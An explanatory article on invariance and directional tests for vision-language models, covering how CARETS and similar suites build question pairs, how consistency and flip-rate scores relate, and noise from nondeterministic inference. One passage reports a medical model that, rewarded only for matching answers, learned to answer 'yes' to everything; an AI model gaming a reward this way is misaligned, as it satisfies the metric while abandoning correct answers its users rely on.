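# Invariance tests for vision-language models: rephrasing, argument order, hypernym substitution and visual obfuscation

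## What an invariance test is and how one is built

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. An invariance test checks whether the model gives the same answer to a question about an image after a tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. The tester may reword the question, swap the order of the things it names, replace a word with a more general one, or blur an irrelevant part of the image. If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but an answer that stays the same may also be wrong.

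Recent models do fail such tests. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. When they asked, "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" about the same image, it answered no.

### Visual question answering and its accuracy figure

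These tests usually use visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA*, where people ask any question they like and the system answers, both in ordinary language. Questions such as "How many bikes are there?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" may require a system to recognise objects, count them or draw on common knowledge. They collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images and had ten people answer each question. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial marks if one or two did. Nearly nine in ten answers are a single word, so marking is easy to automate.

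A benchmark's accuracy figure is the average of its per-question marks, and normally each question is put to the model once, in one wording. The figure therefore doesn't show how the model would do with a second wording. Even separate accuracy figures for two wordings don't show whether the model got the same questions right both times. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly in each wording. Its 25 errors may fall on the same questions both times, or they may fall on entirely different questions, in which case 50 of the 100 have switched between right and wrong without changing the score.

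Something close to this happens in practice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four systems, including the general-purpose models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it changed the answers to between 8% and 23% of them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern without images when they tested 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing typically moved accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, while up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. The researchers had turned off the random sampling that language models normally use to choose words, so random word choice is unlikely to explain the changes.

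### Test pairs

To see such changes, a tester has to compare answers question by question, so the unit of the test must be a pair of inputs, one original and one changed. The original input is an image *I* and a question *Q*, with correct answer *A*. The changed input is an image *I′* and a question *Q′*, with correct answer *A′*. *I′* = *I* when the tester changes only the wording, and *Q′* = *Q* when the tester changes only the picture.

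In an invariance test, *A′* = *A* for every pair, and the model should give the same answer twice. In a directional test, *A′* differs from *A*, for example because the tester has added a negation, and the model should change its answer. A suite needs both, because a system that answers "yes" to everything would pass any invariance test made up of yes/no questions but fail every directional test of that kind.

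Invariance and directional tests both come from CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced for text alone in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Because they thought a single overall score makes it hard to see where a model fails, they arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as negation or the handling of names, and the columns are invariance tests, directional tests and sets of simple examples with known answers. One invariance test changed place names in tweets addressed to airlines, such as "Cuba" to "Canada", which should not affect whether a tweet counts as positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment model changed its classification in 20.8% of cases. A directional test added a phrase such as "You are lame.", after which the rating should not become more positive. The same model's rating did become more positive in 34.6%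 of cases. Directional tests are somewhat broader in CheckList than in VQA, since the expected change can be a movement along a scale as well as a switch between answers.

CheckList in turn borrowed from software engineering. Programmers often cannot say what the correct output of a program is, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the work of Chen, gets around this by checking relations between several outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of *x* can still check that the program returns the same value for *x* and for π − *x*. Invariance tests work on the same principle, so testers can run them on data without correct answers attached, as Ribeiro and colleagues note. But the tester then cannot tell whether a model that gives the same answer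 both times is right or is repeating a mistake.

### How CARETS builds its pairs

*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) applied the idea to VQA and kept the correct answers. The suite has four invariance tests and two directional tests. The third test in the table below uses a hypernym, a more general word ("clothes") that covers a more specific one, its hyponym ("jacket").

| Test | Original | Changed version | Correct answers |
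|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | What colour is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue? | Does the colour of the bottle on the shelf appear more white or blue? | Same |
| Argument order | Is the black vehicle a van or a truck? | Is the black vehicle a truck or a van? | Same |
| Hypernym | Do you see a green jacket? | Do you see any green clothes? | Same |
| Visual obfuscation | A question with the full image | The same question, with irrelevant parts of the image blurred, masked or cropped away | Same |
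| Antonym | Do the wood floors look light? | Do the wood floors look dark? | Different |
| Negation | Are there any apples in this picture? | Are there no apples in this picture? | Different |

CARETS is built from GQA, a dataset of 113,000 photographs and 22 million questions. Hudson and Manning (2019) created GQA because existing VQA benchmarks let systems guess well from the question's wording alone. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, a structured description of its contents. Every object in the graph has a name, a box that marks its position, and usually one to three attributes such as colour or material. Links between objects record relations, such as a girl *eating* a cake or an apple *on* a table. A program can use the scene graph to write a question about the photograph and find the correct answer, without a person having to look at the picture again. CARETS takes its images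 from GQA's validation split.

The program writes its questions from templates, which are sentences with gaps. *CARETS* reports nearly 200 templates, though its counts for the individual question types add up to 207. The templates cover seven types of question. Four are yes-or-no questions about whether one object is present, whether two objects are both present, whether at least one of two objects is present, and whether an object has a certain attribute. The other three offer a choice between two objects, two attributes or two actions.

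Suppose a photograph's scene graph contains a jacket with the attribute "green". The program picks a template of the first type, "Do you see a ___?", fills the gap with "green jacket" and records the answer "yes". For a hypernym pair, it looks up a more general word for "jacket" and writes the second question with "clothes". For a rephrasing pair, it keeps "green jacket" and uses another template of the same type. In both cases the tester knows which part of the question has changed.

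Questions with the answer "no" take more care to generate. A model could correctly answer a question about an elephant in a kitchen without using the image, because kitchens do not contain elephants. A test full of such questions would mostly measure the model's language prior, which is its tendency to give whatever answer the wording makes likely. Jimenez and colleagues therefore use plausible false objects in the "no" questions. Hudson and Manning had used a similar method in GQA. For a photograph of a girl eating cake, a GQA question may be whether she is eating ice cream. Their program selects a false item that is likely both in that relation and alongside the other things in the scene.

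Questions about plausible false objects can be mislabeled, because a scene graph lists only what annotators noted down, and annotators overlook things. For example, a fork is a good false object for a picture of a laid table, but a real one may lie half hidden beside a plate and be missing from the graph. The recorded answer would then be "no" even though the correct answer is "yes".

Automatic question generation can also produce questions with no clear answer, such as one about "the cup" in a photograph of three cups. Hudson and Manning's program uses a bare noun only when object detectors confirm there is only one such object, and otherwise adds a description, as in "the bear on the left". It avoids questions that give the answer away ("What color is the red apple?"), and it does not offer pink as the wrong option when the correct answer is orange. Jimenez and colleagues also check for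 malformed questions.

The resulting suite has 89,048 original questions and, because each item in the visual test comes with five altered images, 194,136 test pairs. Those figures imply about 26,000 visual items and 131,000 visual pairs. The visual test, one of six, therefore accounts for about two thirds of the pairs, which matters when someone cites the total as a measure of the suite's coverage.

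To measure human performance, Jimenez and colleagues had five annotators answer questions from the suite. Annotators could mark a question as "ambiguous", which counted as wrong. The human score therefore falls below 100% because of both people's mistakes and faulty questions, and it gives a rough estimate of the highest score one could reasonably expect. This scoring slightly disadvantages people, because a model can guess the right answer to an unclear question, while an annotator who marks it as ambiguous gets no credit.

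The six VQA systems that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2022 are now outdated, so the design of their tests remains more useful than the scores. The results still indicate what kinds of weakness such a suite can detect, with negation, "or" questions and hypernyms among the worst, but they don't show how current models perform. Evidence on those models has to come from later work, such as that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, or of Zhang and colleagues.

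### Four reasons for expecting the same answer

Researchers often call all these changes "meaning-preserving", and Rosenfeld and colleagues use the term even for shifting an image by a few pixels. Strictly speaking, it fits only one of the four invariance tests in CARETS. In the other three, the answer should stay the same for different reasons. The reason behind each test determines which pairs are valid and what a failure might indicate.

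Rephrasing relies on two questions having the same meaning. If they do, they have the same correct answer for every image, so the tester does not need to know what the image shows. Judging whether the wordings mean the same thing can be subtle. "Does the colour appear more white or blue?" involves a comparison that "What colour is it, white or blue?" does not quite contain. For nearly all bottles this difference will not matter, but for a pale blue one it might.

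Tests that change the order of arguments rely on logical equivalence. Two questions are logically equivalent if they have the same correct answer in every possible situation. "Is there a cup and a plate?" and "Is there a plate and a cup?" are equivalent because the order of the items joined by "and" doesn't affect the answer, and a choice between a van and a truck offers the same options in either order. Logical equivalence is weaker than equal meaning. "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a dog, and is every cat a cat?" always have the same answer, although only the second is about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents like these. Swapping two nouns changes the meaning slightly or not at all, but the tester doesn't have to settle which, because logical equivalence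 is enough to keep the correct answer the same.

Replacing a word with its hypernym, such as "jacket" with "clothes", changes the question's meaning. A green jacket is green clothing, so if the correct answer to the first question is "yes", the correct answer to the second is also "yes". If the first answer is "no", the second could still be "yes", because the image may show green trousers. In the opposite direction, from "clothes" to "jacket", only a "no" to the first question determines the answer to the second. A tester who generated hypernym pairs without checking the answers would therefore produce many that are not invariance tests. Both answers can also be "no", but only if the image contains no green clothing, which the tester has to know from the scene graph. Hudson and Manning use entailment between questions more widely. Once a system has given the colour of an apple, its answers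 to "Is the apple red?" and "Is it green?" should be consistent with that colour.

Visual obfuscation leaves the question unchanged and assumes that the removed pixels are irrelevant to that particular question about that particular image, so its validity doesn't depend on meaning or logic. Blurring the wall behind a bottle should not affect an answer about the bottle's colour. If the question is about "the bottle on the shelf", however, the shelf has to remain visible, because without it nobody can tell which bottle the question refers to. The tester uses the scene graph's boxes to decide what to keep, so a badly drawn box can make a pair unfair.

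A model that answers "yes" about the jacket and "no" about the clothes may lack the knowledge that jackets are clothes, or may have that knowledge and not apply it. This is different from failing to recognize a paraphrase, because the two sentences don't mean the same thing. A model that changes its answer when the background is removed may still interpret the question correctly.

### Templates and free rewriting

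Templates give the tester control. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a program fills the gaps in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of words from three lists, so ten entries per list make a thousand sentences. In VQA, generating the correct answers takes no extra work. But the questions are narrow and somewhat stiff. A thousand pairs from a single template share whatever is odd about that template, so they are much less informative than a thousand independent questions. Hudson and Manning concede that GQA's questions are less natural than those in other VQA datasets, even though they supplemented their own 250 patterns with 274 taken from questions people had written. *CARETS* also acknowledges the limits of templates in its conclusion.

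The alternative is to have people or language models rewrite each question freely. *Cycle Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* introduced VQA-Rephrasings, an early dataset of this kind, to measure how robust VQA systems are to changes in wording. Free rewrites better reflect the range of ways people phrase questions, but they may also change a question's meaning, in which case a different answer can be correct. If 10% of the rewrites in a test changed the meaning, those rewrites alone could in principle produce a flip rate (the share of answers that change) of 10%.

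Testers vary widely in how much they check their rewrites. For *RECAP* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, GPT-4 was told to rewrite each question five times, making the form as different as possible while keeping the answer, and people reviewed a 20% sample. Faghih and colleagues were stricter. They discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original, had a language model judge whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information, and then used a second model to check that each question entailed the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them matched, depending on the dataset. In *SPENCE* (2026), which deals with questions that language models translate into database queries, people judged a little over 85% of 300 paraphrases equivalent to the original. These rates are respectable, but the remaining mismatches are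 not negligible compared with the 8% to 23% of changed answers that Zhang and colleagues found.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) told language models which kind of change to make, such as replacing only the prepositions or turning an active sentence into a passive one. Annotators then checked whether 4,452 results followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the original meaning. The models handled prepositions well, but when they had to switch between active and passive, only about a third of one model's attempts and two fifths of the other's passed all three checks. Most of those failures broke the instruction, for example by also swapping in a synonym, so the figures don't measure how often the meaning changed. Human checking has limits too. On synonym replacements, the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Across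 the kinds of change that divided them, most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

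## Measuring consistency

After collecting a model's answers to a set of test pairs, the tester has to turn them into a score. *CARETS* uses three scores. For a test with *K* pairs, and therefore 2*K* questions, they are:

- accuracy = number of correct answers / 2*K*
- self-consistency = number of pairs whose two answers stand in the expected relation / *K*
- comprehensive accuracy = number of pairs with both answers correct / *K*

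The expected relation between a model's answers is "the same" in an invariance test and "different" in a directional test. Self-consistency doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that makes the same mistake twice in an invariance test still counts as fully consistent.

### How the three scores are related

LXMERT, a neural network trained on images paired with text, was the most accurate of the six systems in *CARETS*. On the hypernym test, which has only yes/no questions, its accuracy was 85.69%, its self-consistency 83.48% and its comprehensive accuracy 77.43%. It answered 88.96% of the original questions correctly and 82.42% of the changed ones. These figures determine how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred.

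| | Changed question right | Changed question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question right | 77.43% | 11.53% | 88.96% |
| Original question wrong | 4.99% | 6.05% | 11.04% |
| Total | 82.42% | 17.58% | 100% |

A pair with two right answers counts fully towards accuracy, and a pair with one right answer counts half. On a yes/no invariance test, a pair has exactly one right answer whenever the two answers differ, because there are only two answers to choose from. The share of such pairs is therefore 1 − self-consistency, and

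accuracy = comprehensive accuracy + (1 − self-consistency) / 2

For LXMERT this gives 77.43 + 8.26 = 85.69, as expected. The formula also holds for yes/no directional tests, where exactly one of the two answers in a pair is right if they are the same. So on yes/no tests any two of the scores determine the third.

The formula fails when a question has more than two possible answers, because both answers in an inconsistent pair can be wrong. For example, a model might call a white bottle blue the first time and red the second. About half of the rephrasing test consists of multiple-choice questions. The formula would give LXMERT an accuracy of 70.0% on these, but its actual accuracy was 67.8%. The difference implies that LXMERT gave two different wrong answers to about 4% of the pairs.

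The table also shows why "flip rate" needs a definition each time it is used. LXMERT changed its answer on 16.5% of the hypernym pairs. Of the questions it originally got right, it got 13.0% wrong after the substitution (11.53 / 88.96), and of those it originally got wrong, it got 45.2% right (4.99 / 11.04). Faghih and colleagues report the latter two kinds of rate for language models.

### How to read a consistency score

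Whether 83.5% is a good self-consistency score depends on the model's accuracy. If LXMERT's errors on the original and changed questions had been independent, it would have answered both questions correctly in 0.8896 × 0.8242 of the pairs and both incorrectly in 0.1104 × 0.1758, for a self-consistency of about 75.3%. The highest possible score was about 93.5%, because the two accuracies differ by 6.5 percentage points and at least that share of pairs must contain one right and one wrong answer. LXMERT's score is a little less than halfway between these two values.

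A more accurate model gets a higher self-consistency score even if its errors are independent. A model with 95% accuracy on both halves of a test would score 90.5% with independent errors. A score of 90% would therefore be unimpressive for that model but remarkable for one with 60% accuracy.

A model with low accuracy can still be highly consistent. The weakest system in *CARETS*, a small network with no pre-training on images, had an accuracy of 52.4% and a self-consistency of 73.4% on the hypernym test. MMBT was far more accurate, at 73.7%, but slightly less consistent, at 70.5%. The weakest system was wrong both times on 34% of the pairs, compared with 11% for MMBT, so much of its consistency came from repeated mistakes.

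A score above the level for independent errors is also weaker evidence of stable behaviour than it may seem, because some questions are harder than others. A model might always answer the easy half of a test correctly and guess at random on the hard half, with a fresh guess for each wording. Its accuracy would be 75% on both wordings, so independent errors would give a self-consistency of 62.5%. Its actual score would be 75%, because its answers would match on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones. The extra 12.5 points would come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

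### Models that always say "yes"

Self-consistency alone can't distinguish a perfect model from one that answers "yes" to every question. Both have a self-consistency of 100% on any yes/no invariance test, but if half of the correct answers are "yes", the second model's accuracy and comprehensive accuracy are both 50%.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, to give matching answers to paraphrased questions about X-rays. When they rewarded only matching answers, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance. They had to add a second training objective that rewarded correct answers.

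Directional tests detect such a model. The table below compares LXMERT's scores on the negation test in *CARETS* with the scores three simple strategies would get. The test pairs each question with a negated version ("any apples" becomes "no apples"), so the two correct answers are opposite. The third strategy answers the original questions as accurately as LXMERT but ignores the word "no" in the negated ones.

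| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, negated | Accuracy, overall | Self-consistency | Comprehensive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Ignoring "no" | 76.1% | 23.9% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| LXMERT | 76.1% | 28.6% | 52.3% | 28.1% | 17.0% |

All four have an overall accuracy of about 50%, so that figure alone can't show whether LXMERT was guessing. A guesser would get half of the negated questions right, but LXMERT got fewer than a third, and its scores are much closer to those of a model that ignores "no". The word did have some effect, since LXMERT changed its answer on 28% of the pairs, including 11% where both answers were wrong. The other five systems changed their answers less often, on 18% to 23% of pairs, and their comprehensive accuracy was between 8.6% and 11.9%.

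Ambiguity in the negated questions could also explain this pattern. When a picture contains no apples, some English speakers answer "Are there no apples?" with "No", meaning that there are none. A model that followed this convention would score the same as one that ignored the negation. People in the human comparison gave different answers to the two questions in 88.5% of pairs, so most of them read the negated question as the test intends. Still, their accuracy was lower on the negated questions (74.0%) than on the originals (82.5%), which the ambiguity may partly explain.

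LXMERT did better on the antonym test, which replaces an attribute with its opposite, such as "light" with "dark". Its accuracy was 79.5%, its self-consistency 71.1% and its comprehensive accuracy 65.0%, compared with 87.5%, 89.0% and 84.0% for people. Four of the other systems had a self-consistency between 55% and 60%. The weakest scored 10.5%, so it gave the same answer to both questions about nine times in ten. The detailed results in the appendix of *CARETS* are a more reliable source for these scores than a summary table in the main text, which appears to have the negation and antonym columns swapped.

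High self-consistency on a directional test doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. A model that reversed its answer whenever a question contained "no" would score 100% on the negation test, even if it got both questions wrong in many pairs. Comprehensive accuracy avoids this problem because it counts a pair only when both answers are correct.

Image-text encoders, which score how well a caption fits a picture instead of answering questions, also need both kinds of test. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured how much the score moved when a caption was paraphrased, and how often the original caption outscored one with a wrong object, colour or number. Paraphrasing shifted the scores of one large SigLIP encoder by 0.013 on average and those of a large OpenCLIP encoder by 0.010, so this test alone would have made the two look similar. But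 SigLIP scored the original above the false caption only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 91% for OpenCLIP.

### More than two versions of a question

Many testers write several variants of each question. They can then report either the share of variants whose answer differs from the original answer (a "flip") or the share of questions with at least one flip. The second figure, the "any flip" rate, grows with the number of variants. If each variant independently has a 7% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of six does so is 1 − 0.93⁶, or about 35%.

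Real variants are rarely independent, so converting between the per-variant flip rate and the any-flip rate requires the answers to individual items. If six variants each flip 7% of items, the any-flip rate is 7% when they all flip the same items and 42% when no item flips more than once.

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) measure the any-flip rate of 18 multimodal models. They present each item in six orders and count it as flipped unless all six answers agree. They chose this measure because it shows whether reordering can change the answer at all, and they warn that studies should be compared only if they use the same number of orderings. In a trial run, three orderings revealed most, but not all, of the flips that six did.

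The choice of measure can roughly double the reported instability. Faghih and colleagues calculated the share of questions where a model's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across all wordings, and the share where its answers received at least two different grades, such as "correct" and "incorrect". For GPT-3.5 on a set of short factual questions, the first share was 21.8% and the second was 39.8%. The highest values across all their models and datasets were about 23% and 47%.

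An any-flip rate counts an item with one stray answer the same as an item whose answers are evenly split. Entropy distinguishes the two by measuring how spread out the answers are. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the answers given, where *p* is the share of variants that received each answer. Six "yes" answers have an entropy of 0 bits, five "yes" and one "no" have 0.65, and three of each have 1. *Visual Reasoning Evaluation of Grok, Deepseek Janus, Gemini, Qwen, Mistral, and ChatGPT* (2025) averages this value over groups of questions whose answer options appear in different orders.

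The maximum entropy depends on the number of options (1 bit for two, 2 bits for four), so testers often rescale entropy scores. Paruchuri and colleagues also reverse the scale, so that 1 means the answers are perfectly stable and 0 means they are evenly spread. Some papers instead calculate entropy using the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" for a single question. This measures the model's uncertainty about one input, but doesn't directly measure how much its answers vary across wordings.

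Entropy ignores correctness, so a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score of 0. Shah and colleagues introduced the consensus score, which counts only correct answers, in *Cycle Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. Their dataset groups each original question with three rephrasings. The score CS(*k*) is the share of *k*-question subsets of a group in which the model answers every question correctly, averaged over the groups.

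If a model gets three of the four questions in a group right, CS(1) is 3/4, the ordinary share of correct answers. There are six ways to pick two questions, and the model gets both right in three of them, so CS(2) is 1/2. CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0. For groups of two questions, CS(2) is the same as comprehensive accuracy except in how answers are marked. Shah and colleagues count any answer that earns partial credit as correct, so agreeing with one of the ten human annotators is enough.

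Pythia, a system that won a 2018 VQA competition, had a CS(1) of 63.4% and a CS(4) of 39.5%. CS(4) would have been about 16% if Pythia's errors had been independent, and 63.4% if they had all fallen on the same groups.

Faghih and colleagues compare the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording with the share that it answers correctly in at least one. They treat the second share as an estimate of what the model knows but can't always retrieve. This is reasonable for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It would be misleading for yes/no questions, because a model that guessed at random on six variants would be right at least once 98% of the time.

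### The noise floor

A model can also give different answers when the input hasn't changed. The flip rate across repeated runs of the same input is called the noise floor. If 5% of items flip in those runs and 7% flip after rephrasing, the new wording can explain only a small part of the 7%.

Paruchuri and colleagues ran one ordering six times to measure the noise floor, the share of items whose answer flipped without any reordering. They then subtracted it from the flip rate across six different orderings. Both measurements need the same number of runs because each extra run is another chance for an answer to flip. On two medical datasets, the noise floor for two Gemini models was between 3% and 15% of items. The subtraction estimates how much instability reordering adds overall, but it doesn't show which individual flips were noise.

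These runs used a temperature of 0. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At 0, the model always takes the most probable candidate, which is why many people expect identical inputs to produce identical outputs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why models often give different outputs for the same input, even when they always choose the most probable next token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. As an extreme example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the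 order in which the software adds numbers. A user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The effect on the probabilities is tiny, but it can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied.

Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the software was slower.

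*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares a small Qwen model's results on the same text when run alone and in a batch of 32. The batch changed the model's preferred next token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.05 apart, a near-tie that occurred at only 4.3% of positions overall. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing.

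Even a rate this low matters for long answers, because each token is another chance to diverge and later tokens build on earlier ones. When the two researchers had a small model write out solutions to maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions. The noise floor is therefore probably higher for a model that reasons at length before answering a visual question than for one that replies with a single word. The floor can also depend on the length of the input. At one length the batch had no effect, while at others it shifted the scores at more than half of the positions. A tester should therefore measure the floor with inputs similar to those in the test.

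Rewording can move a model's scores much further than rounding does. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the margin between "yes" and "no" as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive margin means "yes". On 158 questions about chest X-rays, paraphrasing moved MedGemma's margin by 1.63 on average. In the small Qwen model, 99.9% of the shifts caused by batching were no larger than 0.375, even in the less precise of the two 16-bit number formats tested. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rounding mainly affects answers already close to a tie. Rewording can also overturn a clear preference. For one X-ray, the margin fell from 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" to −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?"

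### How answer extraction affects the score

A tester has to extract the answers from a model's outputs before comparing them, because comparing the full texts counts harmless differences in phrasing as flips. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), which ran five language models ten times on each of eight tasks, therefore reports agreement between raw texts and agreement between extracted answers separately. In the document-processing tasks of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), the text of repeated outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but a language model judged that more than 99% of the outputs agreed in meaning.

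Judging answers by meaning introduces its own errors. A judge that treats "Queens" and "New York City" as equivalent misses a real flip if the question asks for the borough. Paruchuri and colleagues found that using a judge model lowered the measured flip rate for free-form answers by 10 to 90 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. On one dataset with short reference answers, where they could also check correctness directly, the judge gave a flip rate 5 to 11 points higher than the direct check did.

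Even yes/no answers need interpretation, because models don't always begin with "yes" or "no". *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) used a program to classify replies from the language model Llama-3-8B. The first word was enough in 67% of cases. For the rest, the program looked for "yes" or "no" near the start of the first three sentences, and then for phrases such as "I agree" or "Absolutely". It needed a rule to keep "absolutely not" from counting as agreement. Without such a rule, a model that answered "Yes" to one question and "Absolutely not" to its paraphrase would look consistent. About 2% of the replies that the program classified by such patterns opened with one view and then argued for the opposite.

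When a test reorders multiple-choice options, the tester has to translate each answer letter back into the option it stood for before comparing answers. Suppose the options are "van" and "truck", and the tester swaps them. A model that correctly chooses "van" both times will give two different letters, so comparing the letters would record a changed answer. A model that always picks A would appear perfectly consistent, although it chose the van once and the truck once.

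Another approach compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token instead of using the written reply, as Sadanandan and Behzadan do for their flip rates and *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) does for radiographs. This always produces an answer, but not necessarily the one a user would see, because the model might have started with a different word and reached another conclusion. When Sadanandan and Behzadan collected written replies to study individual flips, they kept only pairs in which both replies were unambiguous. This filter is reasonable for finding clear examples, but in a test meant to estimate a flip rate it could remove many of the least stable items, since a model may hedge most on questions where "Yes" and "No" are almost equally probable.

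## Rephrasing the question

A rephrasing test changes the wording of a question but not the image. The two questions should be paraphrases, meaning that they have the same correct answer for every possible image. For yes/no questions, a tester can check this by turning each question into a statement and asking whether each statement entails the other. "There are two monarch butterflies in the image" and "The image shows two monarch butterflies" entail each other, so Qwen2.5-VL was inconsistent when it changed its answer in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test.

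The definition covers every possible image because two questions with different meanings can have the same answer for one picture. For a photograph of a red bus, the correct answer to both "Is the bus red?" and "Is there a red vehicle?" is "yes". This pair can test invariance, but not whether a model recognises a paraphrase.

### Changes of word, syntax and framing

A tester can rephrase a question by replacing a word with a synonym ("cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart") or changing the syntax ("What colour is the cup?" to "The cup in this image is what colour?"). The tester can also change the framing, so that "Is there a mass?" becomes "Can a mass be identified?" or "Is there any sign of a mass?"

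Changing a question's framing can easily violate the definition of a rephrasing. If an X-ray shows a mass, it also shows a sign of one, so answering "yes" to "Is there a mass?" requires answering "yes" to "Is there any sign of a mass?" The entailment runs only in that direction, as it does from "jacket" to "clothes". A faint shadow may be a sign of a mass but turn out to be a blood vessel, so a careful radiologist could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. A model that gives those answers may therefore be right both times, but one that reports a mass and no sign of one contradicts itself.

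"What colour is the bottle?" and "Does the bottle seem more white or blue?" fail for a different reason. If the bottle is green, the second question offers only wrong answers. *CARETS* avoids this by listing the same options in both questions and making sure one of them is correct. The only remaining difference is the slight one between what colour the bottle is and what colour it seems. Some of its yes/no templates differ in the same way, with "Is there" in one and "Does it look like there is" in another.

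### Early results

*Cycle Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah et al., 2019) introduced a training method and a dataset, VQA-Rephrasings. The dataset contains 40,504 questions, each about a different photograph and each with three rewordings written by people. The writers saw the original question and its correct answer, and had to keep that answer the same. Other people then checked the rewordings for grammar and changes of intent. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, or about 1%, and the writers replaced them.

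The writers knew the answer, so they could write a question that had the same answer for that photograph but was not a true paraphrase. For example, the rewordings of "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" include "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?" and "Would this harbour be better for yachts or fishing boats?" If a harbour built for fishing boats were full of yachts, the three questions would not all have the same answer.

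The four systems Shah and colleagues tested scored 9 to 12 percentage points lower on the rewordings than on the originals. Pythia, for example, fell from 64.1% to 54.2%. One system gave four different answers about the contents of a basket: banana, remote, paper and pizza. Loose rewordings like those of the harbour question may account for part of the drop. The systems had also trained on questions in the style of the originals, so the rewordings were less similar to their training questions.

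In the rephrasing test in *CARETS*, a program draws both wordings of each question from the same pool of templates, so neither is more familiar than the other. LXMERT was therefore almost equally accurate on the original questions (67.7%) and the reworded ones (67.9%). But its self-consistency was 83.8%, meaning it changed its answer on about one pair in six. People were 86.2% accurate and 96.6% self-consistent.

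People gave the same wrong answer to both wordings in about 11% of pairs, and these pairs accounted for roughly four fifths of their errors. So their errors usually came from what the question asked about rather than how it was worded. LXMERT repeated a wrong answer in 22% of pairs, which accounted for about two thirds of its errors.

### Newer models

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a test in which three models answered questions about the colours of objects, each worded in eight ways. On average, each of the seven rewordings got the same answer as "What color is the {object}?" 93.9% of the time, and all eight answers agreed in 81.7% of cases. If the rewordings had changed answers independently, all eight would have agreed in only about 64% of cases, so the instability was concentrated in a minority of images.

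A larger model, InternVL-26B, was less stable, with an average agreement of 80%. It gave the colour shown in the image 55% to 57% of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or asked it to "describe" the colour, and more than 76% of the time for the other wordings. Taken literally, "Can you tell me the color?" is a yes/no question, and "describe" calls for a longer reply. These two wordings may therefore have changed the kind of answer the model was starting to give, and not necessarily the colour it identified.

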